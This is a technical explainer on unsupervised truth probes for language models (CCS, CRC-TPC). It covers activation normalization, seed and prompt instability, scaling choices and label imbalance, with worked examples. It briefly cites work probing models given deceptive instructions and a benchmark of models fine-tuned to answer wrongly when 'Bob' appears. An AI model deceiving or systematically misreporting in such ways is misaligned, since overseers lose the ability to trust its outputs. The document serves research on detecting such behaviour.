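# Normalizing contrast-pair activations and the stability of unsupervised truth probes

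## Contrast pairs, unsupervised probes and what stability means

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as its input and sorts statements into two groups, ideally the true ones and the false ones, without training on labelled examples. Researchers hope to recover what a model represents as true even where its written output is wrong. Such probes take little compute to train and are very accurate on some datasets, but they are also erratic. Two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers, a reworded prompt can change the accuracy, and a probe can learn to detect some other property of the text, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. Much of this depends on normalization, the step in which the researcher shifts (and often rescales) the internal states before training.

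### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. Each layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations. Probing work mostly uses the vector at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. The choice of layer varies: Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the last layer by default, while Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, worked mainly at layer 24 of Mistral-7B, three quarters of the way up.

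A linear probe turns one such vector φ into a number between 0 and 1:

p(φ) = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training fits the direction θ and the offset b and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A probe of this form can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true inputs from false ones. Burns and colleagues point out that this requires a model that can evaluate whether an input is true and does so while processing it.

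With labels, training a probe is routine. One collects statements that people have marked true or false and fits a logistic regression. But people make mistakes or do not know the answer, and a probe fitted to their labels inherits the errors. Laurito and colleagues add that human labels may blur the distinction one wants to draw between what a model itself represents as true and what it represents as human opinion. In a companion essay to the 2022 paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) considers future systems whose claims nobody can check. He argues that a method's success on questions people can answer may be evidence about its success on those they cannot, because for a method without labels there is not necessarily any basic difference between the two. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026),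 in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still start from this problem, though their experiments give little reason to think that present methods solve it.

### One question, two endings

Contrast pairs take the place of labels. A contrast pair is a question written out twice with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". We can tell that exactly one of the two texts is true without knowing the answer. The text with the first answer, "Yes", is the positive completion, x⁺, and the text with "No" is the negative completion, x⁻. Running both through the model gives two activation vectors.

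Any question with two mutually exclusive answers can be turned into a contrast pair. Given the review "I loved this movie.", Burns and colleagues ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative, then append "positive" to make one member of the pair and "negative" to make the other. The positive completion is true for this review, but the negative one would be true for an unfavorable review. The names x⁺ and x⁻ refer only to the answer appended, not to whether it is true, and which answer gets which name is arbitrary. In the prompts that Burns and colleagues wrote themselves for the IMDB film reviews, x⁺ ends in "negative".

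The members of a pair differ in their last word and in their truth, and before any correction the last word probably accounts for most of the difference between their activations. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would be useless. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean activation of all positive completions from the activation of each one, and do the same for the negative completions, before training a probe.

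### The CCS loss

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, trains a linear probe on these normalized activations by gradient descent. Its loss is the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own it has a degenerate solution, which is to give every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term makes that solution expensive, because it vanishes only if at least one member of the pair gets a probability of zero. A few invented pairs show how the two work together:

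| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

In the bottom row, the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as probably true. Their probabilities sum to 1.7, and the square of the 0.7 excess over 1 adds 0.49 to the loss. The smaller probability is 0.8, and its square adds another 0.64.

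As the row with 0.4 twice shows, a probe that cannot distinguish between inputs gets a lower loss by outputting 0.4 every time than by outputting 0.5, because the confidence term falls as outputs approach 0 but not as they approach 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) saw no reason to want this downward bias and replaced the term with min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which gives 0.4 and 0.6 the same loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025) also use this symmetric version in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

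### Classifying a pair, and the missing sign

After training, there are two estimates of the probability that the first answer is right: p(x⁺) itself, and 1 − p(x⁻). Burns and colleagues average them:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Questions with p̃ above 0.5 go into one group and the rest into the other. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has p̃ = ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85, so its question goes into the first group.

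Training splits the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "Yes". The top two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every probability p to 1 − p and flips every prediction, but leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. The original loss can change slightly for pairs whose probabilities do not sum to exactly one, but that is again due to the downward bias and has nothing to do with truth.

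In practice, researchers use the correct answers to decide which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on each test set and kept the better score. Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true item outscores a randomly drawn false one. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, the evaluation is supervised even though the training is unsupervised. Keeping the better score also means that accuracy can't fall below 50%, which makes guessing look slightly better than it is. Burns and colleagues tested on 400 questions for most datasets, and at that size a coin-flipping classifier would average about 52%.

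In principle, one can also fix the probe's sign without labels. If the probe tracks truth and puts statements A and B in different groups, one statement is true and the other false. The compound statement "A and B" must then be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This also requires a model that can handle conjunctions. Burns and colleagues describe the method in an appendix but did not use it for their scores.

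### CRC-TPC

The 2022 paper also has a simpler method, Contrastive Representation Clustering via the Top Principal Component (CRC-TPC). For each question, take the normalized activation of the positive completion and subtract that of the negative completion. Call this difference dᵢ. Then find the direction w, of length one, along which the differences vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximizes Var(w·dᵢ)

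This w is the top principal component of the differences. Questions with w·dᵢ above zero form one group and the others form the second.

The two texts in a pair differ only in their ending and truth value, and normalization has already removed the ending's average effect, so the largest remaining difference should be truth. This is an assumption about salience, meaning the variance of the pair differences along a direction, and the calculation doesn't check it. As with CCS, the sign of w is undetermined, because w and −w have the same variance. But CRC-TPC has no random starting point, so the same data give the same w, up to sign.

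CRC-TPC also performs nearly as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues report average accuracies of 70.1% for CRC-TPC and 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They concluded that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy, and that the consistency condition adds little.

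### What the 2022 paper claimed

Burns and colleagues tested six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews and news topics to common-sense reasoning. Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question without examples and the answer it gives the higher probability is taken, after the threshold is shifted so that both answers come out equally often. CCS averaged 71.2% against 67.2% for this baseline, which is the four-point gain reported in the abstract. The averages leave out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than the baseline. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%, well above CCS.

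Burns and colleagues base their claim about prompts on the standard deviation of accuracy across about nine differently worded prompts per dataset, which was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for zero-shot. In a further test, a prefix full of absurd answers lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They cautioned that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the prefix rather than its falsehood.

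In his essay, Burns called the method a prototype and said that it occasionally did no better than chance and seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, thought the direction was promising but that people had often become too enthusiastic based on a rough impression of the results.

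### Four things "unstable" can mean

The 3.2 points above measure spread across prompts. They don't measure how much results vary when training starts from a different random θ, because Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Such figures are easy to confuse, and a change that improves one may not affect the others.

Seed spread is the variation in accuracy among probes trained on the same data from different random initializations. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes per dataset on one layer of Llama-2-7b. At the answer token, accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 93% with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it was 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the accuracy of any single run depends heavily on chance.

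Prompt sensitivity is different because rewording the prompt changes the activations themselves. Farquhar and colleagues tried three wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally gave better accuracy than the plain question. The wording should not affect a probe that detects knowledge, and there is no principled way to choose the right wording.

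Results can also vary between datasets in two ways. The method may work on one dataset and fail on another. Schouten and Bloem got 93% on Amazon but 54% on RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, using the same procedure. A probe trained on one dataset may also fail when applied to others. Burns and colleagues' probes did well on this measure. Those trained on Amazon averaged 71.8% when transferred, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

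In the remaining case, a probe is repeatable but finds the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla's activations. Probes from different seeds learned different features, and a substantial number classified the appended word with 100% accuracy. In a second experiment, the prompts instead stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. These probes agreed across seeds, so they would look better than the first set if judged by seed spread alone, but they predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at classifying the review itself.

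A method that uses no random seed can also fail on every run. Schouten and Bloem applied CRC-TPC to statements about which country a city is in, using the activations at the final full stop. The top principal component classified 51% of the statements correctly, and the second classified 97%. CRC-TPC uses the top component, so every rerun returns the same useless direction. Methods can also pick out the wrong feature when none has been planted. On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, the top direction from Schouten and Bloem's own seed-free method appeared to separate pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy. Canavan and colleagues used political statements that could be sorted by either factual correctness or political leaning. Most methods found political leaning, regardless of which one the prompt specified.

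### Why agreement between seeds is weak evidence of truth

If fifty seeds agree, the loss has one dominant solution on that data. Determining whether that solution is truth requires a separate test, such as scoring the same probes against a rival feature, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion. Even a high score against true labels can mislead if truth and the rival feature coincide in the test data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which examines probes on models under honest and deceptive instructions, notes the long-standing point that accuracy does not necessarily show that a probe detects the property it is named for. Where labelled deceptive examples exist, it recommends fitting the probe on both deceptive and compliant contexts.

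Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss itself can't distinguish truth from other yes/no properties. Any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, can be coded as h = 1 or 0. If a probe outputs h for the positive completion and 1 − h for the negative one, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, which a perfect truth probe could match but not improve on.

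The proof shows that such a probe exists, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth rather than some other feature. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express this solution or that gradient descent will find it, and in practice a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1. The feature a probe learns depends on which features are prominent in its training activations, and therefore on the model, the prompt, and whatever the researcher has subtracted beforehand.

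## Centering and scaling over the whole dataset

The formula in Burns and colleagues treats positive and negative completions as two groups. It subtracts the group's mean from each activation and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

φ̃(x⁺) = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻

The means and standard deviations are vectors, so each coordinate of the activations is normalized separately. The calculation needs no labels, because the researcher knows which answer each text ends with. Subtracting the mean is called centering, and dividing by the standard deviation is called scaling. Together they are whole-dataset normalization, or Burns-Norm. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that centering is important for CCS to work at all and that scaling is less essential.

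The "Yes" and "No" texts need separate means, because subtracting one overall mean would move every activation by the same amount and leave the two groups as far apart as before.

### A zero-loss probe that only detects "Yes"

A probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No" makes both terms of the CCS loss zero. This is the simplest case of the proof by Farquhar and colleagues, with h = 1 for every question. But the probe puts all questions in the same group, so its accuracy is 50% on a dataset where each answer is right half the time.

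A linear probe may not be able to express other zero-loss solutions, but it can easily express this one because the appended word is often the last thing the model has read. Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates. The first records the appended answer and is 2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No", an offset of 4. The second records truth and is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The right answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so the mean of the "Yes" texts is μ⁺ = (2, 0) and the mean of the "No" texts is μ⁻ = (−2, 0).

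| Right answer | Text ends in | Raw activation | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Yes | No | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| No | Yes | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| No | No | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |

On the raw activations, a probe with θ = (1, 0) and b = 0 depends only on the appended answer. It gives every "Yes" text a probability of 0.88 and every "No" text 0.12, for a loss of 0.014. A probe with θ = (0, 1) depends only on truth. It gives true texts 0.73 and false texts 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. Both losses approach zero as the weights grow, but the first probe needs only half as much weight to reach the same loss, because the answer moves the activations twice as far as truth does. Gradient descent would therefore probably favor the first probe.

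After centering, the first coordinate is zero everywhere, so the probe with θ = (1, 0) outputs the same number for every text. Its lowest possible loss is 0.20, reached when that number is 0.4. The truth probe's loss is still 0.072.

A supervised probe doesn't need this step because it can learn from the labels to ignore the answer-token direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision*, a blog walk-through of the method that takes much of its code from the original authors, gives a small demonstration using 100 Amazon reviews. A logistic regression fitted to the raw, uncentered pair differences gets 92% of the held-out reviews right. CCS has no labels, so the offset has to be removed before training.

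Subtracting the group mean removes the average effect of the answer wherever it appears in the text, so the answer need not come last. In one test, Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" before the review, so that both texts in a pair ended in the same words. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews with DeBERTa, against about 94% with the ordinary prompts, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from differently trained versions of the model.

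### Centering also sets the threshold

CCS puts a question in the first group if its averaged probability p̃ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Both probabilities come from the same θ and b, and the sigmoid function always increases, so the condition comes down to

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The offset b has dropped out. It affects training, but for a given θ it has no influence on how the probe classifies a pair. With centering and no scaling, we can write the same condition in terms of the raw activations:

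θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > θ·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Centering moves the threshold from zero to the average pair difference. Without centering, a probe with even a little weight on the answer-token direction could put every question on the same side of the threshold.

The threshold shift in the zero-shot baseline is a similar correction, needed because language models often favor one answer whatever the question. It raised the baseline's average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Centering a probe's inputs also relies on the assumption that each answer is right about half the time, but it uses the mean difference as the dividing point and does not force an exact fifty-fifty split.

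### What equal means rule out

Centering gives each group a mean of exactly zero. A linear probe computes the score θ·φ̃ + b before applying the sigmoid, so the average score is b in both groups. If every "Yes" text scored above every "No" text, the averages would differ. No linear probe can therefore separate the two groups completely on the data used for centering, which rules out the solution that outputs 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No".

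In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published a theorem that goes further. If two classes, here "Yes" texts and "No" texts, have the same mean activation, no linear predictor of the class from an activation can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, provided that the loss is a convex function of the predictor's score. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The theorem underlies their method LEACE, which erases a concept from activations by making the class means equal.

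The proof uses convexity. In logistic regression, for example, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a "Yes" text with score s and log(1 + e^s) for a "No" text. Both functions are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over each group is at least the loss at the group's average score. That average is b in both groups, so the predictor's loss is at least as large as that of a predictor that ignores the activation and always outputs b. For cross-entropy the converse also holds, so if the group means differ, some linear predictor has a lower loss than any constant predictor.

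The research group EleutherAI, which worked on a more robust successor to CCS in 2023, used LEACE to erase the linear information about which member of a contrast pair an activation comes from. This makes the means of the two groups equal, as centering does by shifting each group separately.

The theorem does not strictly cover CCS, because it applies to a loss that compares each score with a class label. The CCS loss uses no labels and depends on the two scores of a pair together. It is also not convex. In the example above, θ = (0, 10) and θ = (0, −10) both have a loss of almost zero, because one classifies every text correctly and the other gets every text wrong. Their midpoint, θ = (0, 0), outputs 0.5 everywhere and has a loss of 0.25, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

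An extreme case shows what can slip through. Imagine 100 pairs and a direction along which the scores are as follows:

| Number of pairs | Score of "Yes" text | Score of "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −99 | 99 |

Both groups have a mean of zero, yet guessing "Yes" for positive scores and "No" for negative ones identifies the appended answer 99% of the time. Logistic regression gains nothing from this direction, as the theorem implies, because the one outlying pair raises the average cross-entropy to 1.30, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. The CCS loss for that pair, however, is almost zero, because its two probabilities are practically 0 and 1, which is both consistent and confident. The other 99 pairs contribute 0.072 each, and multiplying the weights by ten reduces their loss to almost zero too. A CCS probe could therefore settle on this direction and answer "Yes"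 to 99 questions out of 100, even though the data are perfectly centered.

In the discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a commenter described simulating data in which two coordinates each helped to separate two classes. After removing the direction joining the class means, the commenter found that no decent linear classifier remained, and suspected that this was a fact of linear algebra rather than of language models. Roger agreed that the effect isn't specific to neural networks and that equal means usually make a good linear classifier hard to find, but he added that this isn't true of all data. Outliers can shift a mean a lot while hardly affecting a classifier's accuracy, so ruling out accurate classifiers would require equalizing something more like the medians.

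Roger's experiments suggest that such outliers are not a big problem in practice. He took normalized activations from UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and removed the direction joining the mean of the true texts to the mean of the false ones. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. By contrast, removing the direction that CCS had found, on UnifiedQA with all datasets combined, lowered the accuracy of a new CCS probe only from 92% to 91%. The difference between the means thus contained essentially all the linear information about truth. The appended answer probably behaves similarly, but Roger did not test that, and removing a direction is a stronger intervention than centering because it removes all variation along that direction, while centering subtracts a constant from each group and preserves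 the variation within it.

### CRC-TPC centers its own input

CRC-TPC finds the direction w along which the pair differences vary most. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) begins by subtracting the mean of its input, and the mean of the raw pair differences is μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average effect of the answer. PCA therefore finds the same w whether or not the researcher has already removed this effect.

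EleutherAI describes CRC-TPC without any prior normalization. If X⁺ and X⁻ hold the activations of the positive and negative completions, w is the unit vector that maximizes

wᵀ[Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻)]w − wᵀ[Cov(X⁺, X⁻) + Cov(X⁻, X⁺)]w

The first part is large for directions along which the activations vary a lot. The second part has a minus sign, so it is large for directions along which the two members of a pair move in opposite ways. Covariances measure deviations from the mean, so adding a constant to all "Yes" activations doesn't change the formula's value.

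In the two-coordinate example, the raw pair differences are (4, 2) when "Yes" is right and (4, −2) when "No" is right. The first coordinate is always 4, so its variance is zero, while the second has a variance of 4. PCA therefore picks the second coordinate, which is the truth direction. Without PCA's built-in centering, the method would pick the direction with the largest average square. The average square is 16 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second, so the method would return the first, which is the answer-token direction.

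Centering still matters for the threshold, because the top component in real data will rarely be exactly perpendicular to the answer-token direction. If the component is w = (0.6, 0.8), the raw differences score 4.0 and 0.8. Both are above zero, so all questions are put in one group. After centering, they score 1.6 and −1.6, and the classification is perfect. A researcher using CRC-TPC can skip the separate centering step when computing w, but has to subtract the mean difference before comparing scores with zero.

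### Three accounts of the scaling step

It is unclear what Burns and colleagues divided by. The formula in their main text divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. In an appendix, they give a formula that only subtracts the mean, but then say that in practice they also divide by a single number for each group, based on the average length of the group's activation vectors and on √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The wording leaves open whether this number is the average length divided by √d or multiplied by it. Division is the more natural reading, since it makes a typical coordinate about 1 in size.

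The released code contains a third version of the normalization. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems in that code, states that the GitHub repository does not normalize variance by default. It also notes that the implementation scales using vector lengths rather than coordinate by coordinate, which agrees with the appendix and contradicts the main text. The normalization function in *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision* only subtracts the mean.

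Reimplementing CCS from the main text therefore gives the probe different training inputs than running the repository with its default settings. Whether that matters depends on the kind of scaling.

### One scale for both groups

Suppose first that we divide all activations, positive and negative, by the same number s. A linear probe can undo this completely, because

θ·(φ/s) + b = (θ/s)·φ + b

Scaling the whole dataset by one factor can't add or remove solutions, because every probe on the scaled data has a counterpart on the unscaled data with the same outputs and loss. This also holds if each coordinate has its own scale, as long as both groups share it.

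Scaling can still change which solution training finds. Burns and colleagues start each run from a random θ of length one. If the activations have length L, the first scores are typically around L/√d in magnitude. The appendix's scaling, on the more natural reading, makes L about √d, so the first scores are around 1 and the probabilities mostly lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If the activations were ten times longer, the first scores would be around 10, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.00005, compared with 0.25 at zero. Most pairs would then start with near-certain probabilities determined by the random draw of θ.

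Burns and colleagues implement the offset b as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1, and include it in the unit-norm vector that initializes the probe. Rescaling the activations leaves that extra input at 1, so it changes how much the offset contributes relative to the other weights. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* calls this initialization weird.

During training, the scale affects how fast the probe learns each feature. CCS uses AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts per step, whatever the size of their inputs. If one coordinate varies by about 10 and another by about 0.1, equal steps in their weights change the probe's output about a hundred times more through the first coordinate than through the second. The probe therefore learns features on the larger coordinate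 faster at first. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this advantage.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every step. With its default decay of 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.01 that Burns and colleagues used, weights shrink by 0.01% per step, or about 10% over 1,000 steps. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reports that turning weight decay off made the CCS loss on test data much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat, so even this mild regularization affects which probe training produces. Its effect on each feature depends on the scale of the inputs, because a probe needs larger weights to make confident predictions from features with small values, and larger weights lose more to decay.

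Dividing all activations by a single number leaves CRC-TPC's top component unchanged, because every variance changes by the same factor. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation can change the top component. Suppose the pair differences have a variance of 16 on one coordinate and 4 on another, and the second coordinate tracks truth. Without scaling, CRC-TPC selects the first coordinate. If the activations have a standard deviation of 8 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, scaling changes the variances of the differences to 16/64 = 0.25 and 4/1 = 4, so CRC-TPC selects the second coordinate instead.

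In this example scaling helps because the first coordinate varies mostly between questions, for instance with their subject matter. Variation that both members of a pair share increases the standard deviation but cancels in the pair difference, so dividing by the standard deviation demotes the coordinate. With other numbers the same calculation could demote truth. Coordinates are also not features. A feature usually spreads over many coordinates, and scaling them one at a time reweights the features in a way that is difficult to predict. (Whitening, which equalizes the variance along every direction, is the more thorough form of this operation.)

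### Separate scales for the two groups

Burns and colleagues scale each group separately in both the main text and the appendix of their paper. A probe can't fully absorb this scaling into its weights because it applies the same θ to both members of a pair. It would need θ/s⁺ for positive completions and θ/s⁻ for negative ones.

When the two scales differ, the question's content no longer cancels in the pair difference. Suppose a question's subject matter puts both of its texts 10 units above average on some coordinate. If s⁺ = s⁻ = 1, the pair difference there is 10 − 10 = 0. If s⁺ = 1 and s⁻ = 1.25, it is 10 − 8 = 2. With the same unequal scales, a truth feature that is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones gives a difference of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 when "Yes" is right. The subject matter, which is unrelated to either answer, now affects the pair difference about as much as truth does.

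The two scales are probably closer in practice than in this example, because the texts in a pair are identical except for the answer and their activations probably vary by similar amounts. With s⁻ = 1.01, the leak would be only 0.1. Still, one can center the groups separately, pool them, and compute a single scale from both, which keeps whatever benefit scaling brings and lets the shared content cancel.

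### The evidence on scaling is thin

Researchers disagree about whether scaling matters. Burns and colleagues call it less essential than centering and think many choices of scale would be reasonable. Some researchers who later replicated their work centered the activations but did not scale them, reasoning that scaling does not affect the performance of CCS. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, however, scaling matters a lot with even the slightest regularization.

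These claims can all be true. Without regularization, and with training that runs until the loss stops falling, a shared scale should make little difference because the same solutions are available. But people normally run CCS with AdamW's default weight decay and a fixed number of steps, so the warning in the bug list applies to the standard procedure.

None of these works reports accuracies for the same probes with and without scaling, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also don't compare how much results vary across seeds under each setting, which would be more interesting here because a shared scale acts mainly through initialization and optimization. The experiment would take little compute, but until someone runs it, a difference between two CCS papers may be partly due to one scaling the activations and the other not.

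### How much the CCS loss adds

When the input is centered contrast pairs, the method for finding a direction makes a modest difference. Burns and colleagues compare CCS with CRC-TPC and a second clustering method, Bimodal Salience Search (CRC-BSS). CRC-TPC maximizes the variance of the pair differences, while CRC-BSS searches for a direction along which they form two tight clusters. It projects the differences onto a candidate direction to get scores, adds the variance of the scores below zero to the variance of those above zero, and divides by the variance of all scores, so a small ratio means two compact, well-separated groups. The search starts from 20 random directions and keeps the one with the lowest ratio.

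The accuracies of the two clustering methods differ slightly between two tables in the paper, although the captions describe the same setting. The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across prompts, calculated for each model and dataset and then averaged.

| Method | Main comparison | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.2 (3.2) | 71.2 (3.2) |
| CRC-TPC | 69.2 (4.7) | 70.1 (4.1) |
| CRC-BSS | 69.8 (4.3) | 70.2 (3.7) |

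In the main comparison, CRC-TPC reaches 97% of CCS's accuracy and CRC-BSS reaches 98%. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that the consistency condition adds little. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the similarity, because guessing would already reach about 70% of CCS's accuracy. CRC-TPC achieves 91% of CCS's gain over a 50% baseline, and CRC-BSS achieves 93%. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points is at best weak evidence of a real difference.

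The offset b, which the clustering methods lack, cancels when CCS classifies a pair, as shown above. All three methods therefore classify a pair by whether its difference falls above or below zero along a chosen direction. Any difference in accuracy, including CCS's small lead, must come from the choice of direction, though b may influence that choice during training.

Roger's results with untrained probes support the same conclusion. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports the accuracy of random directions, drawn the way CCS draws them at the start of training but left untrained. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%. A random direction can do this well if truth accounts for a large share of the variation in the normalized pair differences. Roger recommends that future work use random probes as the baseline instead of a 50% guess. In a reply, Burns doubted that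 random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, which he considered a large margin.

Consistency still plays a part in the clustering methods. EleutherAI's formula for CRC-TPC favors directions along which the two members of a pair have opposite scores, which is a loose form of the requirement that their probabilities add up to one. PCA on pair differences gets the same preference from the subtraction. The similar accuracies therefore show that the specific loss function is unnecessary, but they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from consistency and how much from high variance.

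EleutherAI tried to separate the effects of the variance and consistency parts of the formula by giving them adjustable weights. It also added two terms, one that favors similar scores for paraphrases and one that uses labels. It tested the resulting probes on Quirky Models, a benchmark of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt and answer correctly when "Alice" appears. It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, with standardized prompt templates, the equal mixture of variance and consistency that corresponds to CRC-TPC had an AUROC of 0.611. The best settings all included variance and left out consistency, and reached 0.648.

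On this benchmark, the consistency part slightly hurt performance and the variance part helped. This surprised EleutherAI, since there is no principled reason why truth should have high variance. All the effects were small, and the group considers the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The test also suited the probes poorly, because they read activations at the appended answer, where the models had not been trained to behave differently for Alice and Bob.

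High variance does not always indicate truth either. On T0, the model that Burns and colleagues left out of their averages, CRC-TPC scored 58.9% in the main comparison, with a standard deviation of 13 points across prompts. CCS scored 77.6% and CRC-BSS 76.7% on the same normalized activations. CRC-BSS has no explicit consistency term, so it presumably did better than CRC-TPC because it searches for two compact clusters. Centering had removed the average effect of the answer for all three methods, but the largest remaining variation on this model was often unrelated to truth.

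## When true and false answers are unbalanced

Centering removes the average difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. If each answer is right for half the questions, half the texts in each group are true, so centering removes only the effect of the answer itself. If "Yes" is right for most questions, the "Yes" texts are mostly true and the "No" texts mostly false, so centering also removes the average difference in truth between the groups.

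Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed this while trying to replicate the 2022 paper and described it in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. The problem depends on the label balance q, the share of contrast pairs whose positive completion is true. The overall mix of true and false texts is always even, because every pair contributes one of each. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all ten of their datasets, so they could not have seen the problem in their experiments, and their weak result on GPT-J, where CCS averaged 61.7%, must have some other cause.

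### How much of the truth signal is lost

Angsten and Hays argue with diagrams. The algebra below is not theirs, but it puts numbers on their argument.

Suppose truth contributes +t to the pair difference when "Yes" is right and −t when "No" is right. Its average over the dataset is

q·t + (1 − q)·(−t) = (2q − 1)t

Centering subtracts this average along with the average effect of the answer. Pairs where "Yes" is right move from t to 2(1 − q)t, and pairs where "No" is right move from −t to −2qt. The salience of truth, which is the variance of these values, is now

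q·[2(1 − q)t]² + (1 − q)·[2qt]² = 4q(1 − q)t²

In real data, the pair differences along the truth direction also vary for other reasons. The last column of the table assumes that this variation is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5t and that the probe points exactly along the truth direction.

| q | "Yes" is right | "No" is right | Salience of truth | Accuracy with noise |
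|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | t | −t | t² | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.4t | −1.6t | 0.64t² | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.2t | −1.8t | 0.36t² | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.02t | −1.98t | 0.04t² | 52% |
| 1 | 0 | no such pairs | 0 | 50% |

At q = 0.9, most pairs are only 0.2t above the threshold, and noise pushes about a third of them below it. The probe gets 69% of the questions right, while always answering "Yes" would get 90%. At q = 1, no truth signal is left and the probe's accuracy is at chance. The results are the same for q = 0.1 and q = 0, with the two answers swapped.

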